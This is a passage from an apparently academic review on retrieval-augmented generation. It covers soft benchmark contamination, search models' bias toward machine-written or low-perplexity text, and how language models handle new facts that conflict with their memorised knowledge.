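Replacing the names in a benchmark removes known facts, but the type of question may still be familiar. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) examined semantic duplicates of test questions in training data. A semantic duplicate is worded differently from the test question, but learning to solve it is enough to solve that question. For example, one question in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The training data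 of Olmo 3, an open model, contained a differently written program for the same task.

Soft contamination is the presence of equivalents of test questions in the training data. Researchers searched all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and a 1% sample of its earlier data, and found equivalents for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Developers usually remove test questions from training data by looking for matching strings of text, which misses most equivalents. The best standard method caught only 6.5% of the CodeForces equivalents and fewer than 1% of the MBPP equivalents.

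To measure the effect on scores, the researchers split each of three benchmarks in half and trained Olmo 3 on equivalents of the questions in one half. They then tested it on the other half and on a related control benchmark. The ranges in the table cover different ways of writing the equivalents.

| Benchmark | Unseen half, before | Unseen half, after | Control, before | Control, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
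| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 66.0% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3% | 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9% | 28.4–36.8% | 50.1% | 49.3–50.7% |
| MBPP (Python problems) | 46.4% | 53.6% | 55.3% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, accuracy on the unseen half rose by up to 22 points, about as much as on the half whose equivalents the model had trained on. Training on non-equivalent texts that a similarity search ranked close to MuSR changed accuracy by less than 3 points. Spiesberger and colleagues call the result shallow generalisation, meaning that a gain extends to unseen questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

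The evidence that the gain does not transfer further is weak. The control for MuSR was TrueDetective, a set of detective stories on which Olmo 3 scored little better than the 24% expected from guessing. A model could have become better at solving mysteries in general and still have failed these. For ZebraLogic, there was no gain to transfer, and the control consisted of science questions, which have little in common with logic puzzles.

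MBPP is an exception to the pattern, because equivalents of its questions also raised accuracy on HumanEval, another set of Python problems, by 11.7 points. The model may have learned something about programming that was useful on both benchmarks. With exact copies of MBPP questions, accuracy on HumanEval instead fell from 55.3% to 49.2%.

The researchers also tested a more realistic proportion of equivalents, matching the rate at which MBPP equivalents occur in Olmo 3's data. They mixed 500 equivalents of MuSR questions into 10,000 training examples, with four for each question in one half of the benchmark. On the unseen half, the three models trained this way scored 10 to 11 points higher than versions trained without the equivalents. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the version without equivalents got worse during training.

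These results matter for familiarity rules because developers often tune a method on one part of a benchmark and test it on another. Suppose a developer uses half of HotpotQA to choose the weight α in FaviComp and reports accuracy on the other half. This guards against a value of α that suits only the first half. But the questions in both halves came from the same source and were written the same way, so what the model knows about one half probably extends to the other. Even questions the developer held back may be familiar to the model, so a good score on them does not show that the method would work on new material.

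The soft contamination study changed what models learned in training, not how context was selected, so it did not test a familiarity rule either. Soft contamination could still help such a rule raise benchmark scores. A model that has seen many equivalents of a benchmark's questions should find worked examples in the same style predictable, so the rule would tend to choose them. These examples would suit the reserved half of the benchmark as well as the half used for tuning.

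## Whether search models favour predictable text

In the methods described so far, developers deliberately choose predictable text. A search model could also come to favour such text by accident, even though developers train it only to find relevant passages.

Most search models turn the question and each passage into vectors, then rank the passages by how well their vectors match the question's. Developers usually start from a language model such as BERT, which learned to fill in missing words, and train it further on questions paired with relevant passages. Such models often rank machine-written text above human-written text with the same meaning, a tendency known as source bias. Since text from one language model tends to be predictable to similar models, source bias could be a preference for low-perplexity text.

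### How researchers measure source bias

Researchers have a language model rewrite every passage in a collection without changing its meaning, then search the originals and rewrites together. For each source they calculate NDCG, a score that rises as relevant passages come nearer the top, and count passages from the other source as irrelevant. The usual measure is

relative difference = (NDCG_human − NDCG_machine) / (½ × (NDCG_human + NDCG_machine)) × 100%

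A negative relative difference means the search model favours machine-written text. For example, if a correct human-written passage comes first for 24% of questions and a correct machine-written one for 31%, the relative difference is −25.5%.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* that this measure confuses a passage's source with its relevance. In their example, human-written passages take six of the top ten places, but the machine-written passages score higher because several of the human-written ones are irrelevant or have no relevance label. They propose comparing each source's share of the top places, giving more weight to higher places. The difference between the shares runs from −1, if every top passage is machine-written, to 1, if every one is human-written.

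### Perplexity as the cause

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Perplexity-Trap* that low perplexity causes source bias. They had Llama 2 rewrite passages from three collections (web searches, COVID-19 research and scientific papers) at several sampling temperatures. A higher temperature makes a model choose unlikely words more often, which raises perplexity but should leave the meaning much the same. Human judges found the rewrites and originals equally relevant in at least 19 of every 20 comparisons.

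Relevance scores from the search model ANCE fell as perplexity rose, with a correlation below −0.8 on all three collections. This correlation is between the averages for each temperature, so the link may be much weaker for individual passages.

Comparing individual passages has a different problem, because a passage's subject can affect both its perplexity and its relevance. Wang and colleagues therefore used a two-stage regression. This method relies on an instrument, a third quantity that changes perplexity but has no connection with the subject. Their instrument was the source of the text, coded as 1 for machine-written and 0 for human-written:

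perplexity = β₁ × source + remainder

relevance score = β₂ × predicted perplexity + remainder

The first equation predicts perplexity from the source alone. In the second, β₂ is the estimated effect of perplexity on the score. With only two sources, β₂ is the average difference in score between them divided by the average difference in perplexity. For example, if rewriting lowers perplexity by 0.4 and raises the score by 0.2, β₂ is −0.5.

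Testing six search models on three collections gave 18 estimates. Ten were statistically significant, and all ten were negative, as the theory predicts. Five of the ten came from web searches and only one from scientific papers. For ANCE, the effect was significant only on web searches, although its temperature correlations had been strong on all three collections.

The regression assumes that the source affects the score only through perplexity. But rewriting can also shorten a passage, move its main point to the beginning or replace a vague word with a specific one. If these changes accounted for 0.15 of the 0.2 gain in the example above, the true effect of perplexity would be −0.125, but the regression estimate would still be −0.5.

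Length seems to affect how strongly search models favour machine-written text. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) replaced a set of rewrites that were mostly shorter than the originals with longer ones. Five search models still favoured machine-written text on most collections, but often by much less. A different language model wrote the longer rewrites, which may also have changed their perplexity, so the test does not show exactly how much of the preference came from length.

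### The argument from training gradients

Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why a search model might reward low perplexity. Let L₁ be the error a model makes when it fills in missing words, and let L₂ be the relevance score with its sign reversed, so that training reduces both. A gradient shows how each error responds to a small change in the passage's vectors, v. Under certain conditions,

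∂L₂/∂v = K ⊙ ∂L₁/∂v

where every entry of K is positive and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The two gradients then agree in sign, so a step that makes the passage easier to predict also tends to raise its relevance score.

The proof requires that the vectors of a question and a relevant passage point in the same direction, and that search training leave the link between vectors and words intact. It also requires that WWᵀ = I, where W is the matrix that turns vectors back into words, so every entry of WWᵀ off the diagonal must be zero.

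This last condition is doubtful for BERT. If it held, WWᵀ would be the same size as its diagonal by the standard measure of matrix size. Wang and colleagues report that the whole matrix is about 50 times as large, which suggests that the condition fails, although they take it as support. The theorem may still describe a real tendency. Some indirect evidence supports this, since search models that were better at filling in missing words generally ranked passages better too, with the exception of Contriever.

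If perplexity is the cause, a system that never calculates it would still weakly favour familiar text whenever it searched. Removing an explicit perplexity filter from a later step would not remove this preference.

### Correcting the scores

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called Causal Diagnosis and Correction (CDC), which subtracts the estimated effect of perplexity from each score:

corrected score = relevance score − β₂ × perplexity

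Because β₂ is usually negative, the correction raises the scores of the least predictable passages most, whereas a familiarity rule would favour the most predictable ones. The researchers estimated β₂ from 128 training examples based on web searches and applied the correction to the top ten results, without retraining the search model.

The correction moved the relative difference for the TAS-B model from −49.2% to −10.0% on web searches and slightly improved its ranking quality. On COVID-19 research, it reduced the bias of all six models, but the ranking quality of the BERT-based model fell from 53.7 to 45.9. Other losses in ranking quality were below 2 points.

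On scientific papers, the correction often went too far, leaving four of the six models further from balance than before and now favouring human-written text. ANCE, for example, went from −1.6% to +26.3%. An effect measured on one collection can evidently be the wrong size for another, so developers would need to check the correction on their own system's documents.

The correction's successes are weak evidence about what causes the bias. Machine-written text has lower perplexity on average, so penalising low perplexity would shift rankings towards human-written text even if the search model were responding to something other than perplexity.

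### The same models before and after training

Xion and Nejdl (2026) point out in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* that earlier studies examined only finished search models, most of which had been trained on MS MARCO, a large set of web searches with passages that people had marked as relevant. Xion and Nejdl tested four models before and after this training. The table shows the relative difference for the top result, in per cent, on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and NQ320K, a version of Natural Questions.

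| Search model | SciFact, before | SciFact, after | NQ320K, before | NQ320K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | −117.2 | −37.7 | +51.0 | −17.2 |
| Contriever | +19.9 | −25.5 | +17.7 | −22.6 |
| AugTriever, first version | −11.3 | −75.9 | −95.6 | +7.4 |
| AugTriever, second version | +8.4 | −71.4 | −91.3 | −5.3 |

Before training on MS MARCO, four of the eight values show a preference for human-written text and four show a preference for machine-written text. After training, seven show a preference for machine-written text. Only five values moved in that direction, although Xion and Nejdl describe the shift as consistent. The other three initially showed a very strong preference for machine-written text, which training weakened or slightly reversed.

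Some of the large percentages also rest on few questions. After training, the first AugTriever model ranked a correct human-written passage first for 9 of the 300 SciFact questions (3.0%) and a correct machine-written one first for 20 (6.7%). Contriever gives the clearest evidence, because its preference reversed on both collections and it still answered many questions correctly.

Other training data had different effects. After training on the human-written version of NQ320K, all four models favoured human-written text on that collection. Contriever's relative difference was 96.4%, but it was −49.7% when the model was trained on the machine-written version instead, meaning that it favoured machine-written text.

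Xion and Nejdl then tested the perplexity explanation. They attached BERT's word-prediction layer to each search model so that they could calculate perplexity from the model's own vectors. For each question, they compared the human-written passage with its rewrite and checked whether the one with lower perplexity also had the higher relevance score. It did in about half of the pairs, as would be expected by chance. For Contriever on SciFact, this was true of 42.2% of pairs before training on MS MARCO and 46.1% afterwards, by which point the model clearly favoured machine-written text.

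This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that a search model gives higher scores to text that is predictable to it. It does not rule out a small effect, because the test counts pairs without measuring how much their scores differ. BERT's prediction layer may also fit a retrained model poorly.

These results mean that developers cannot infer a search model's preference from its design. Two versions of Contriever with the same design can favour opposite sources, so switching versions can change what the target model reads even if the rest of the system stays the same.

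### What relevance labels teach

The labels used in training may explain why MS MARCO has this effect. Huang, Bi and colleagues found that passages marked as relevant are often well edited and read like answers, while the rest of the collection is more varied and less polished. The relevant passages had lower perplexity by about 0.21 standard deviations, measured with Llama 3 8B. Machine rewrites also had lower perplexity than their human originals, by 0.27 standard deviations. A search model could therefore learn to treat polished text as more relevant, and so favour machine-written passages.

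The training method encourages such shortcuts. It teaches a model to tell relevant passages from negative examples, which are passages that it should rank lower. Apart from a constant for each question, the ideal score is

score = log [P(passage | relevant to the question) / P(passage | negative example)]

Suppose a polished style is 1.5 times as common among relevant passages as among negative examples on the same subject. The ideal score then gives polished passages an extra log 1.5, or about 0.41, even though polish does not help answer the question.

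Huang, Bi and colleagues tested this by training BERT on MS MARCO with different negative examples. They measured the preference as the difference between the two sources' shares of the top five search results, averaged over 14 collections.

| Negative examples | Share difference | Ranking quality (NDCG) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages from other questions | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| The same, plus similar passages found by search | −0.097 | 0.493 |
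| Only similar passages found by search | −0.109 | 0.487 |
| Similar passages, all relevant to other questions | −0.023 | 0.478 |

In the first row, the relevant passages and the negative examples come from the same pool, so style cannot separate them, and the preference is weak. The passages found by search are harder to tell from relevant ones, which could also have affected the result. The last row controls for this difficulty with similar passages taken only from the relevant pool. The preference is again weak, which suggests that the cause is a difference in style, not difficulty.

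These averages overstate the improvement somewhat, because preferences for human and machine text on different collections partly cancel out. The average size of the preference, regardless of direction, fell from 0.099 in the second row to 0.050 in the first. Balanced training examples therefore removed about half of the bias but slightly reduced ranking quality.

A wider comparison fits this explanation. Five search models trained on relevance labels favoured machine-written text in all 70 combinations of model and collection, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Three others, trained without such labels, had mixed preferences. After these three were trained on MS MARCO, their preferences shifted towards machine-written text in 34 of 42 combinations, and they favoured it in 38.

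A search model trained only on Natural Questions favoured machine-written text on all 14 collections. This is harder to reconcile with Xion and Nejdl's finding that training on NQ320K produced a preference for human-written text. However, they tested their models on the collection used for training, so the models may have learned to recognise its human-written passages.

On this account, low perplexity is one feature of the style that search models learn to score highly, and its direct link with their scores is very weak. Across about 57.6 million pairs of questions and passages, the correlation between perplexity and relevance score ranged from −0.021 to −0.033, so perplexity accounted for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. An effect this small could still decide the order of two passages with nearly equal scores.

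The same data give some reason to think that polished text can also contain new information. Passages with rarer words scored very slightly higher, and machine rewrites tended to contain rarer words than the originals. A search model might therefore rank a polished rewrite above the original bulletin about Maren Okulis, the new head of the invented Tidal Survey Agency, but the rewrite would still contain her name. Ranking a polished page about her predecessor above the bulletin would be a greater problem, and studies that compare passages with the same meaning do not test for it.

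Keyword search, which uses no neural model, can show a similar preference depending on how the question is worded. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested four keyword methods on eight collections. When people wrote the questions, the methods favoured human-written passages. When GPT-4 rephrased the questions, results shifted towards machine-written passages in all 32 combinations of method and collection, enough to reverse the preference in about half of them. Keyword methods rank passages higher when their word frequencies match the question's, so a system that has a language model write its search queries may favour machine-written text even if it never uses perplexity.

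### When the target model reads both kinds of text

The target model can add its own preference after the search. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave models two passages for each question, one retrieved from Wikipedia and one written by a language model. They selected questions for which only one passage led to the correct answer. The two kinds of passage had similar average lengths and appeared in random order.

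Given both passages, GPT-4 answered 91.3% of the Natural Questions items correctly when only the machine-written passage led to the correct answer, but 17.7% when only the retrieved passage did. It had answered all of the latter questions correctly when given the retrieved passage by itself. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models showed the same pattern. Such conflicts were fairly uncommon. Only the retrieved passage led to the correct answer for 763 of the 12,367 questions tested with GPT-4. All four models date from 2023, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current models.

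GPT-3.5 favoured the machine-written passage even when it contradicted the model's answer from memory, so agreement with what the model already believes probably does not explain the preference. Tan and colleagues tested this by keeping only questions for which the model's answer from memory differed from the answers in both passages. On Natural Questions items where the retrieved passage was right, GPT-3.5 followed the machine-written passage 67.8% of the time and the retrieved one 12.9%. It gave its answer from memory less than 1% of the time.

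Two other features made more difference. The machine-written passages overlapped more with the question's wording, and the preference for them generally grew as the difference in overlap widened. They were also complete texts, whereas the retrieved passages were fragments of about 100 words cut from longer articles. When the researchers cut the machine-written passages in the same way, the preference weakened. On a scale where 1 means always following the machine-written passage and −1 always following the retrieved one, it fell from 0.61 to 0.22 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.75 to 0.48 for GPT-3.5.

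The study did not measure perplexity, so it does not show that models follow these passages because they are familiar. Familiarity is hard to separate from overlap with the question, because a passage that repeats the question's wording is also easier to predict after the question. Most of the models showed a stronger preference for their own text than for another model's, which would fit either familiarity or a shared style.

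In a system that never calculates perplexity, finding the right passage may therefore not be enough if a machine-written one contradicts it. The risk is greatest when a system deliberately combines retrieved passages with text written from a model's memory. When Jung and colleagues placed the two side by side, scores usually fell. Dividing documents at natural breaks instead of after a fixed number of words should make the retrieved passages more complete and so more likely to influence the answer.

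## Why the same rule can fail on new material

A familiarity rule can keep new facts out of the prompt whether a developer chose the rule or a search model applies something like it by accident. The argument that this lowers accuracy on new material has four premises:

1. New facts tend to be improbable to the target model.
2. A familiarity rule therefore tends to pass over new facts or alter them.
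3. New questions need those facts.
4. Established benchmarks contain few such questions.

If all four premises hold, the rule can do well on an established benchmark and badly on new material. Each premise has exceptions, which help identify the systems where the rule is most likely to do harm.

### Are new facts improbable?

Models are usually worse at predicting text written after their training data ended, so researchers use this to estimate when that was. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) describes a method from Cheng and colleagues, who measured each model's perplexity on versions of the same data from different months. They took the month with the lowest relative perplexity as the model's effective cutoff.

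A model can also assign low probability to a fact it has learned. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined cases in which four open models gave an outdated answer but could also produce the newer fact. Putting a date at the start of the prompt produced the newer answer in 61–81% of these cases. A familiarity rule could therefore favour an outdated page even if the target model was trained on the update.

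The main exception is a new fact that the model could have guessed. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) uses Spain's win over Argentina in the 2026 World Cup final as an example of an event that makes a model's knowledge out of date. A model trained before the final could not have learned the result, but it might give "Spain" a fairly high probability because Spain was a strong team. It might also give a fairly high probability to answers such as "yes", "unchanged" or "two". New facts are most likely to have a low probability when they consist of unfamiliar names or exact figures.

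### Does the rule reject them?

A long article about a new discovery may still look familiar to a model overall, because one unknown surname adds little to the perplexity of a long text, and differences in style can easily matter more. Very surprising tokens are also rare in new text. The phrase "distortions-sensitive", from the abstract discussed in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, was among the most surprising 0.18% of tokens in abstracts that the same journal published after Llama 3 8B's cutoff.

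The rule also keeps any fact that appears in every candidate passage, though it can lose the fact if it rewrites the passages. For example, FaviComp's formula can replace a new agency head's name with her predecessor's.

The closest evidence that systems select against unexpected answers comes from search models. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested eight of them on pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer. For a question about Mukul Roy's citizenship, one sentence gave India and the other Bulgaria. The researchers used each model's own word predictions to measure how much more probable one answer was than the other, and tested 1,000 pairs per model in which the model assigned the real answer a higher probability.

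If the answer had made no difference, each search model would have ranked the likelier answer higher in about half of the pairs. The actual share ranged from 62.5% for DPR, an older model, to 94.6% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. In the half of the pairs with the largest differences in likelihood, the Qwen model ranked the likelier answer higher 99.0% of the time.

In a harder test, the search models ranked pairs of sentences in which one addressed the question and the other contained the expected answer but was about something else. For a question about Mukul Roy's citizenship, the pair was "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria" and "Mukul Roy died in India". The models ranked the off-topic sentence higher in 36.6% to 65.0% of pairs.

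The alternative answers in these tests came from other people or places, so most were probably false and the likelier answer was often the true one. Avigad and colleagues therefore also used questions with several correct answers, and all eight search models still favoured the answer that seemed familiar to them. The main tests used very short sentences, in which one word has more influence than in a normal passage. This may explain why Huang, Bi and colleagues found almost no correlation between a whole passage's perplexity and its relevance score. Avigad and colleagues' experiment also used the search model's predictions, not the target model's, so it shows a mechanism similar to a familiarity rule but does not test such a rule.

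Query expansion can fail in a similar way. *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (2025) found that expansions written from a model's own knowledge helped less when the model did not know the subject. The model could then add unrelated terms or names of things that do not exist.

Methods that use a language model can still work well on new material when they select by relevance. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) tested GPT-4 on 21 questions and 420 passages that it had not learned. GPT-4's ranking scored 90.5 on NDCG, a measure of ranking quality, compared with 55.8 for keyword search. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) ran a larger test, using 148 queries and documents from after April 2025. The question-likelihood method of Sachan and colleagues, which leaves out the familiarity of the passage, scored 52.2 on this test, compared with 46.4 for keyword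 search.

### Which questions need new facts?

A question asked this week may be about an old fact, such as a treaty from 1990. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), researchers had models judge the truth of claims in several languages. They expected higher accuracy on claims made before each model's training cutoff, but found no such difference for most models and languages. One explanation they give is that a claim made after the cutoff can concern an event from before it. To decide whether a question is new to a model, a researcher therefore has to test whether the model can answer it without context, because the question's date is not enough.

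That test casts doubt on the premise that old benchmarks contain few new questions. Llama 3 8B, the main model in the FaviComp experiments, answered fewer than a fifth of the HotpotQA questions without context, and an even smaller share of those in MuSiQue. Most of the questions were new to Llama in the sense that it could not answer them without context, yet FaviComp still beat plain summaries on both datasets.

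The likely explanation is that a model can fail to recall a fact without assigning it a low probability. The answers to these questions come from Wikipedia, which Llama's training data very probably included. The model may be unable to name a film's director unaided but still assign the name a fairly high probability once the summary has mentioned the film and its year. It can't do this for an official who took office last week, because the appointment wasn't in its training data. The premise is therefore more accurate if it refers to facts that were missing from the training data. Old benchmarks contain few such facts for any recent model, even if the model gets many of their questions wrong.

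### Three meanings of "reduced generalisation"

Researchers may mean different things by "reduces generalisation", and in some of these senses a method can reduce generalisation and still be the better choice. Suppose a usefulness rule, which selects the passages that most raise the probability of the correct answer, scores 80% on questions familiar to the model and 70% on new ones. The table shows three invented results for a familiarity rule on the same questions.

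| Meaning | Known questions | New questions | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy on new material | 90% | 10% | 80 |
| A wider gap between known and new | 90% | 75% | 15 |
| A gain that does not carry over | 90% | 70% | 20 |

The familiarity rule should be avoided only if it lowers accuracy on new material. In the second row, its accuracy falls by more than the usefulness rule's 10 points between the benchmark and new questions, but it is still more accurate on both. In the third row, it does no harm on new questions, though a developer who had seen only the benchmark would expect too much of it.

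The gap is also hard to measure because old and new questions often differ in difficulty. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* reports that scores were 5–15% lower on recent queries than on established benchmarks. But the size of the drop depends heavily on which collections are compared. Zephyr-7B, one of the best rerankers, scored 62.7 on the recent queries and between 31.1 and 80.7 on ten older collections. Difficulty can also matter more than familiarity. In FAMICOM, Li and colleagues found that complexity predicted accuracy better than familiarity did.

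Selecting text to help a model answer one question may not help it answer others. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026) tested this by keeping a quarter of each text, chosen to suit one question. The model gpt-6-luna answered that question correctly 77% of the time, compared with 67% after random deletion. On other questions about the same text, the selection was on average no better than random deletion. It helped mainly when the second question needed the same evidence as the first. The cause differs from that of a familiarity rule, because the text was selected to suit a question rather than the model's memory.

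FaviComp's results also fit this pattern best, because it outperformed plain summaries mainly when the retrieved passages lacked the answer. If the target model has no memory of a subject, FaviComp should do no better than plain summaries, but also no worse. It would do worse only if it changed new facts that the passages state correctly, and its tests on older material could rarely reveal such errors.

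### How the mix of questions decides the result

As in the earlier comparison of familiar and informative passages, the better rule depends on the share of known questions, here called p. The first row of the table above gives

familiarity rule = 90p + 10(1 − p)

usefulness rule = 80p + 70(1 − p)

| Share of known questions | Familiarity rule | Usefulness rule |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 79% |
| 86% | 79% | 79% |
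| 30% | 34% | 73% |

On a benchmark with 90% known questions, the familiarity rule wins by 3 points. For users who mostly ask about recent events, with 30% known questions, it loses by 39. The rules tie when

p = loss on new questions / (gain on known questions + loss on new questions)

which is 60 / (10 + 60), or about 86%.

The share of known questions at which the two rules tie depends heavily on how much the familiarity rule loses on new questions. If it scored 60% on new questions instead of 10%, it would lose only 10 points there, and the rules would tie at 50% known questions. The familiarity rule would then be the better choice for many systems. A developer therefore needs to know the size of the loss as well as the mix of questions, and a benchmark with few new questions gives a poor estimate of both.

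These scores are invented, but they show that a small benchmark gain is weak evidence of how a system will do on new questions. FaviComp's lead of three or four points over plain summaries, for example, is compatible with a large loss on new questions, a small one or none. The mix also changes while a system is in use, because facts change after the model's training data was collected. A rule that suits a newly released model may suit it less a year later.

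### MemoReason and the benefit of familiar content

Unfamiliar content may also lower accuracy even when the evidence reaches the model. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2026) tested this with pairs of real and fictitious documents. The researchers took the introductions of 100 documents on well-known subjects, mostly from Wikipedia, and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten fictitious versions of every document by replacing the names, dates and numbers, while keeping the sentences and the reasoning the same. If a real text listed 14 casualties, with 9 injured and 5 dead, the new numbers also had to add up.

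Some questions required the model only to find a stated fact, while others required arithmetic, a comparison of dates or another inference. Some answers changed with the new names and numbers, some stayed the same, and some questions had no answer in the document. The models had instructions to use only the document.

All nine models did significantly worse on the fictitious versions when a question needed reasoning and its answer changed. The drops ranged from 6.5 to 8.1 points. The table shows four of the models.

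| Model | All questions, real | All questions, fictitious | Drop on reasoning with changed answers | Errors that repeat the real answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 7.8 points | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 8.0 points | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 6.6 points | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 6.6 points | 3.2% |

The last column covers reasoning questions that a model got wrong in the fictitious version. If the models had answered from memory instead of using the documents, many of these wrong answers should have matched the answer to the real version. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of them matched across the nine models.

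This result alone is not conclusive, because a model could have used its memory on the real document and had nothing to recall about the invented names in the fictitious one. Tighidet and colleagues therefore ran another test with four models, keeping the real names and changing only the numbers and dates. A model that relied on recall should often have given the old answer, but the models did so only 2.0% to 3.2% of the time.

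Familiar content therefore seems to help in some way other than supplying the final answer. Knowing the people and places in a text might make it easier to keep track of them or to notice a mistake in the reasoning. Invented names may also be harder to process because they split into more tokens. The experiment did not identify the cause. For one model with public training data, the researchers found no clear link between how common a document's names were and the size of the drop.

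Real news usually combines familiar names with new facts, so the researchers also tested such mixtures. Most of the seven models were least accurate when the researchers replaced 50% to 80% of the names and numbers with fictitious ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.9% at 80% replacement and 92.3% at 100%. The differences are under one percentage point, so they are only weak evidence that a mixture is harder than a wholly unfamiliar text.

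MemoReason gives some support to selecting context by familiarity, since familiar content improved reasoning. Gu and colleagues, however, found that models given the necessary documents did at least as well with invented names as with real ones. The benefit of familiarity was also small compared with the drop in performance when the evidence was missing. Claude still answered more than nine in ten questions about invented people and places, which it could not have done without the documents.

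### When a new fact contradicts an old one

A new fact often replaces something the model learned in training, so the model may give either the old answer or the new one. Earlier studies disagreed about which is more likely. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models gave the answer they had learned in training about 47% of the time, whereas Xie and colleagues found that models followed the passage they were given about 96% of the time.

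*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes this difference to the quality of the passages. Longpre and colleagues swapped one name in a text that otherwise still fitted the original name, while Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the new answer. More generally, the paper argues that results depend on whether the model sees only a document, has already given its own answer, or has instructions about which source to trust.

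He tested this on five models with 450 questions, mainly about films, books and other creative works. Each document was a single sentence with a wrong answer. The table shows how often the models followed it. The last column comes from a separate test on 100 of the questions, in which the model was instructed to rely on its own knowledge.

| Model | Document alone, famous subjects | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, famous subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
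|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

Four of the five models nearly always accepted the document when it was the only source. They accepted it less often after they had given their own answer, especially on famous subjects. In systems that have a model draft an answer before they search, the draft may therefore make the model less likely to accept a correction.

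The instruction made the largest difference. When the prompt told the models to answer only from the document, all five almost always did. Telling them to use their own knowledge lowered that rate by 29 to 94 points.

The results may overstate how easily a document overrides an answer that a model has learned firmly. Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases there was no correct learned answer to override. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using only questions that all five of its models reliably answered correctly. When given documents with arguments for a wrong answer in psychology, economics or health, the models still adopted that answer in most cases. Only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict, so a user would often not learn that the model had changed its answer.

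Models followed the document least often when its claim was implausible. FaithEval, a benchmark with openly counterfactual claims, was the only dataset Luo and colleagues used on which the models did not usually follow the document. This may help explain a less encouraging result in *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025). The researchers identified claims that each of six models consistently treated as true, then gave the model passages that agreed with or contradicted those claims. Although told to use only the passage, every model was less accurate when the passage contradicted the claim. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible contradictions than with passages that agreed.

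The implausible passages were very strange. One attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. News is rarely so odd, so 31 points is probably too high an estimate of the accuracy lost with ordinary new facts. But plausible contradictions also lowered accuracy, so models can fail to use a credible new fact that is in the prompt.

The effect nearly disappeared when the models only had to copy out the sentence that contained the answer, so the difficulty seems to arise when a model has to interpret a passage or reason from it rather than just locate information in it. Repeating the passage in the prompt also made the models rely on it more. The opposite error, relying on the passage when told to ignore it and answer from memory, was just as serious. Under that instruction, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 33.7% with a plausible contradiction.

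Fouilhé and colleagues found that such results can vary greatly with the form of the prompt. They tested 31 open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" followed by a question about the capital. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often, but rewording the question alone could change how often a model did so by up to 95 points. A measurement with one form of question may therefore be of little use in predicting how the same model would treat new facts in another system.

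They also replaced the single false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens that supported it. This raised the probability of the answer from the context on all 31 models, by 1 to 57 percentage points. A short bulletin may therefore have two disadvantages. New names make up more of its text, which raises its perplexity and makes it less likely to be selected. If it is selected, it offers less supporting detail to outweigh the model's memory.

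Facts that change often may be especially hard to correct by supplying context. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) reports that context changed models' answers less readily for such facts than for facts that never change. Users would want the opposite, because changing facts are the ones that need updating. Jeripity Venkata found no comparable effect when measuring change by the number of edits to a subject's database entry, but his questions were mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film.

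Tests with invented contradictions also exaggerate the problem. Augenstein and her colleagues found that documents returned by real searches contradicted the models less often than the invented ones did, and that models rejected them less often. Even without a contradiction, a model may add details from memory to what it reads. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) gave nine models up to 50 facts about a subject and asked for a description. With the longer lists, about 30% of the statements in the answers came from memory. A model could therefore report a new appointment correctly but add an outdated detail about the same organisation.

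### Selecting a fact and using it

To answer a new question, a system has to put the new fact in the prompt and the model has to use it. If lucky guesses are rare,

accuracy on new questions = s × f

where s is the share of questions for which the prompt contains the new fact, and f is the share of those for which the model answers from it.

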